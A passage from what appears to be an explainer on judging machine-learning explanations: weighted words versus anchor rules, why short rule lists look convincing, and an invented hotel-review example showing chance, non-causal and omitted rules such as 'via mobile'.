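| LIME | – | 2.55 | 2 people |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that weighted words have higher fidelity than rules. But the comparison strongly favours logistic regression, because the classifier it imitated was also linear. The gap could be much smaller with a neural network that responds to combinations of words.

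The explanation people trusted most also had the highest fidelity, but their reasons suggest that they were judging its plausibility rather than recognising its accuracy. They preferred words that seemed related to films or sounded like a review, and a list of typical review words would have met that standard whether or not the classifier used them.

Also, the fidelity of 0.99 is for the full set of 10,000 weights, which is more than anyone in the study could have read. The few top-weighted words may match the classifier far less well. A high score for a complete surrogate can therefore make a short, untested extract seem credible.

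Anchors ranked last for trust but seemed the most useful, because people generally answered faster with them. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants were also faster with anchors. But Cesarini and colleagues don't report how accurate the answers were, so the faster answers may not have been better. Their participants were also classifying the reviews themselves, not predicting the classifier's output, so a hint could save them time even if it didn't accurately describe the classifier.

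The anchors also did poorly on other reviews. With 10,000 words available, an average anchor covered 7% of reviews and was correct for 65%, presumably of those it covered. This is far below the 95% precision that anchors normally have to reach on altered copies of their own text.

### Why a short list is convincing

Published lists are short because space is limited and readers get tired, but shortening them also makes them more appealing. Suppose a method returns 300 rules and only a third look sensible. Ten rules drawn at random would all look sensible about once in 81,000 draws. An author who picks ten good examples can produce such a list every time, even without meaning to deceive. Showing the ten highest-scoring rules is more honest, but readers still don't see the other 290.

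Readers also make rules seem plausible by coming up with explanations for them. Zhang and colleagues report "this film → negative" for one classifier and "this film → positive" for another, and either is easy to explain. Perhaps annoyed reviewers write "this film" to keep their distance, or fans write it to recommend one film above others. An explanation is no evidence for a rule if the reader would have accepted the same phrase with the opposite label.

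Some researchers test such stories. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) starts from words that strongly influence a classifier of fake reviews but make little sense to people. A language model suggests a writing habit that could explain each word. The researchers then test whether that habit distinguishes fake reviews from genuine ones, whether it does so in other data, and whether the result depends on the words the classifier learned.

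Trying to make an explanation convincing can make it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models edited texts to try to change their own decisions. When prompts guided the models with rationales, the edits were smaller and closer to people's reasons for the label, but they were less faithful, meaning that they changed the models' decisions less often.

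Missing rules are harder to judge than bad ones because readers have nothing to question. The law students who saw no mention of race had no rule to object to. It is also hard to interpret a result with no rules at all. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns on one part of their collection of preferred and rejected answers, and none was significant. They point out that there may be no surface pattern to find, or that their method may be unable to express it. Their patterns must be short pieces of code, which rules out most differences of topic or style.

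An invented example shows how these effects combine. A classifier labels hotel reviews and outputs "negative" for half of them. A program extracts ten rules for "negative" from a sample of its outputs. A researcher tests each rule on several hundred new reviews from the same website, and deletes the rule's phrase from reviews that contain it.

| Phrase | Labelled negative in the first sample | Labelled negative in new reviews | Average drop in p(negative) after deletion |
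|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 9 of 9 | 51% | 0 points |
| cockroach | 12 of 12 | 97% | 3 points |
| never again | 28 of 29 | 96% | 9 points |
| rude | 46 of 48 | 95% | 11 points |
| dirty | 57 of 60 | 94% | 12 points |
| refund | 33 of 35 | 93% | 8 points |
| smelled | 26 of 28 | 91% | 6 points |
| broken | 40 of 44 | 90% | 7 points |
| via mobile | 180 of 200 | 91% | 38 points |
| front desk | 85 of 100 | 84% | 0 points |

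Someone who saw only the phrases would probably accept nine and reject "via mobile". "Corridor" is a chance pattern, though it looks plausible because guests complain about noise in corridors. If 2,000 unrelated words each occur in nine reviews, about four will appear only in reviews labelled "negative". The classifier labels new reviews containing "corridor" negative no more often than other new reviews.

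"Front desk" predicts the classifier's output because guests mention the front desk when they complain. But deleting the phrase doesn't change the output, so the classifier must be using the rest of the complaint. Testing the rule on new reviews would not reveal this.

The rule that matters most is "via mobile", a phrase the website adds to reviews sent from a phone. Most of those reviews in the training data were complaints, so the classifier learned to treat the phrase itself as negative. It may therefore label a happy guest's short phone review "negative". If the researcher removes the phrase as noise before publishing, the list will look better but omit the classifier's most serious fault.

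The reader who crossed out "via mobile" was right that it has no bearing on a hotel's quality, but wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores it. Seven of the reader's ten guesses about what the classifier uses were correct, which could easily make the reader confident in the other three.

Researchers can measure this effect by mixing false rules into the list. They could show half of the readers "corridor → negative" and the other half "corridor → positive", and do the same with other phrases that the classifier is known to ignore. If readers accept both versions about equally often, their approval of the remaining rules is weak evidence that those rules are real.
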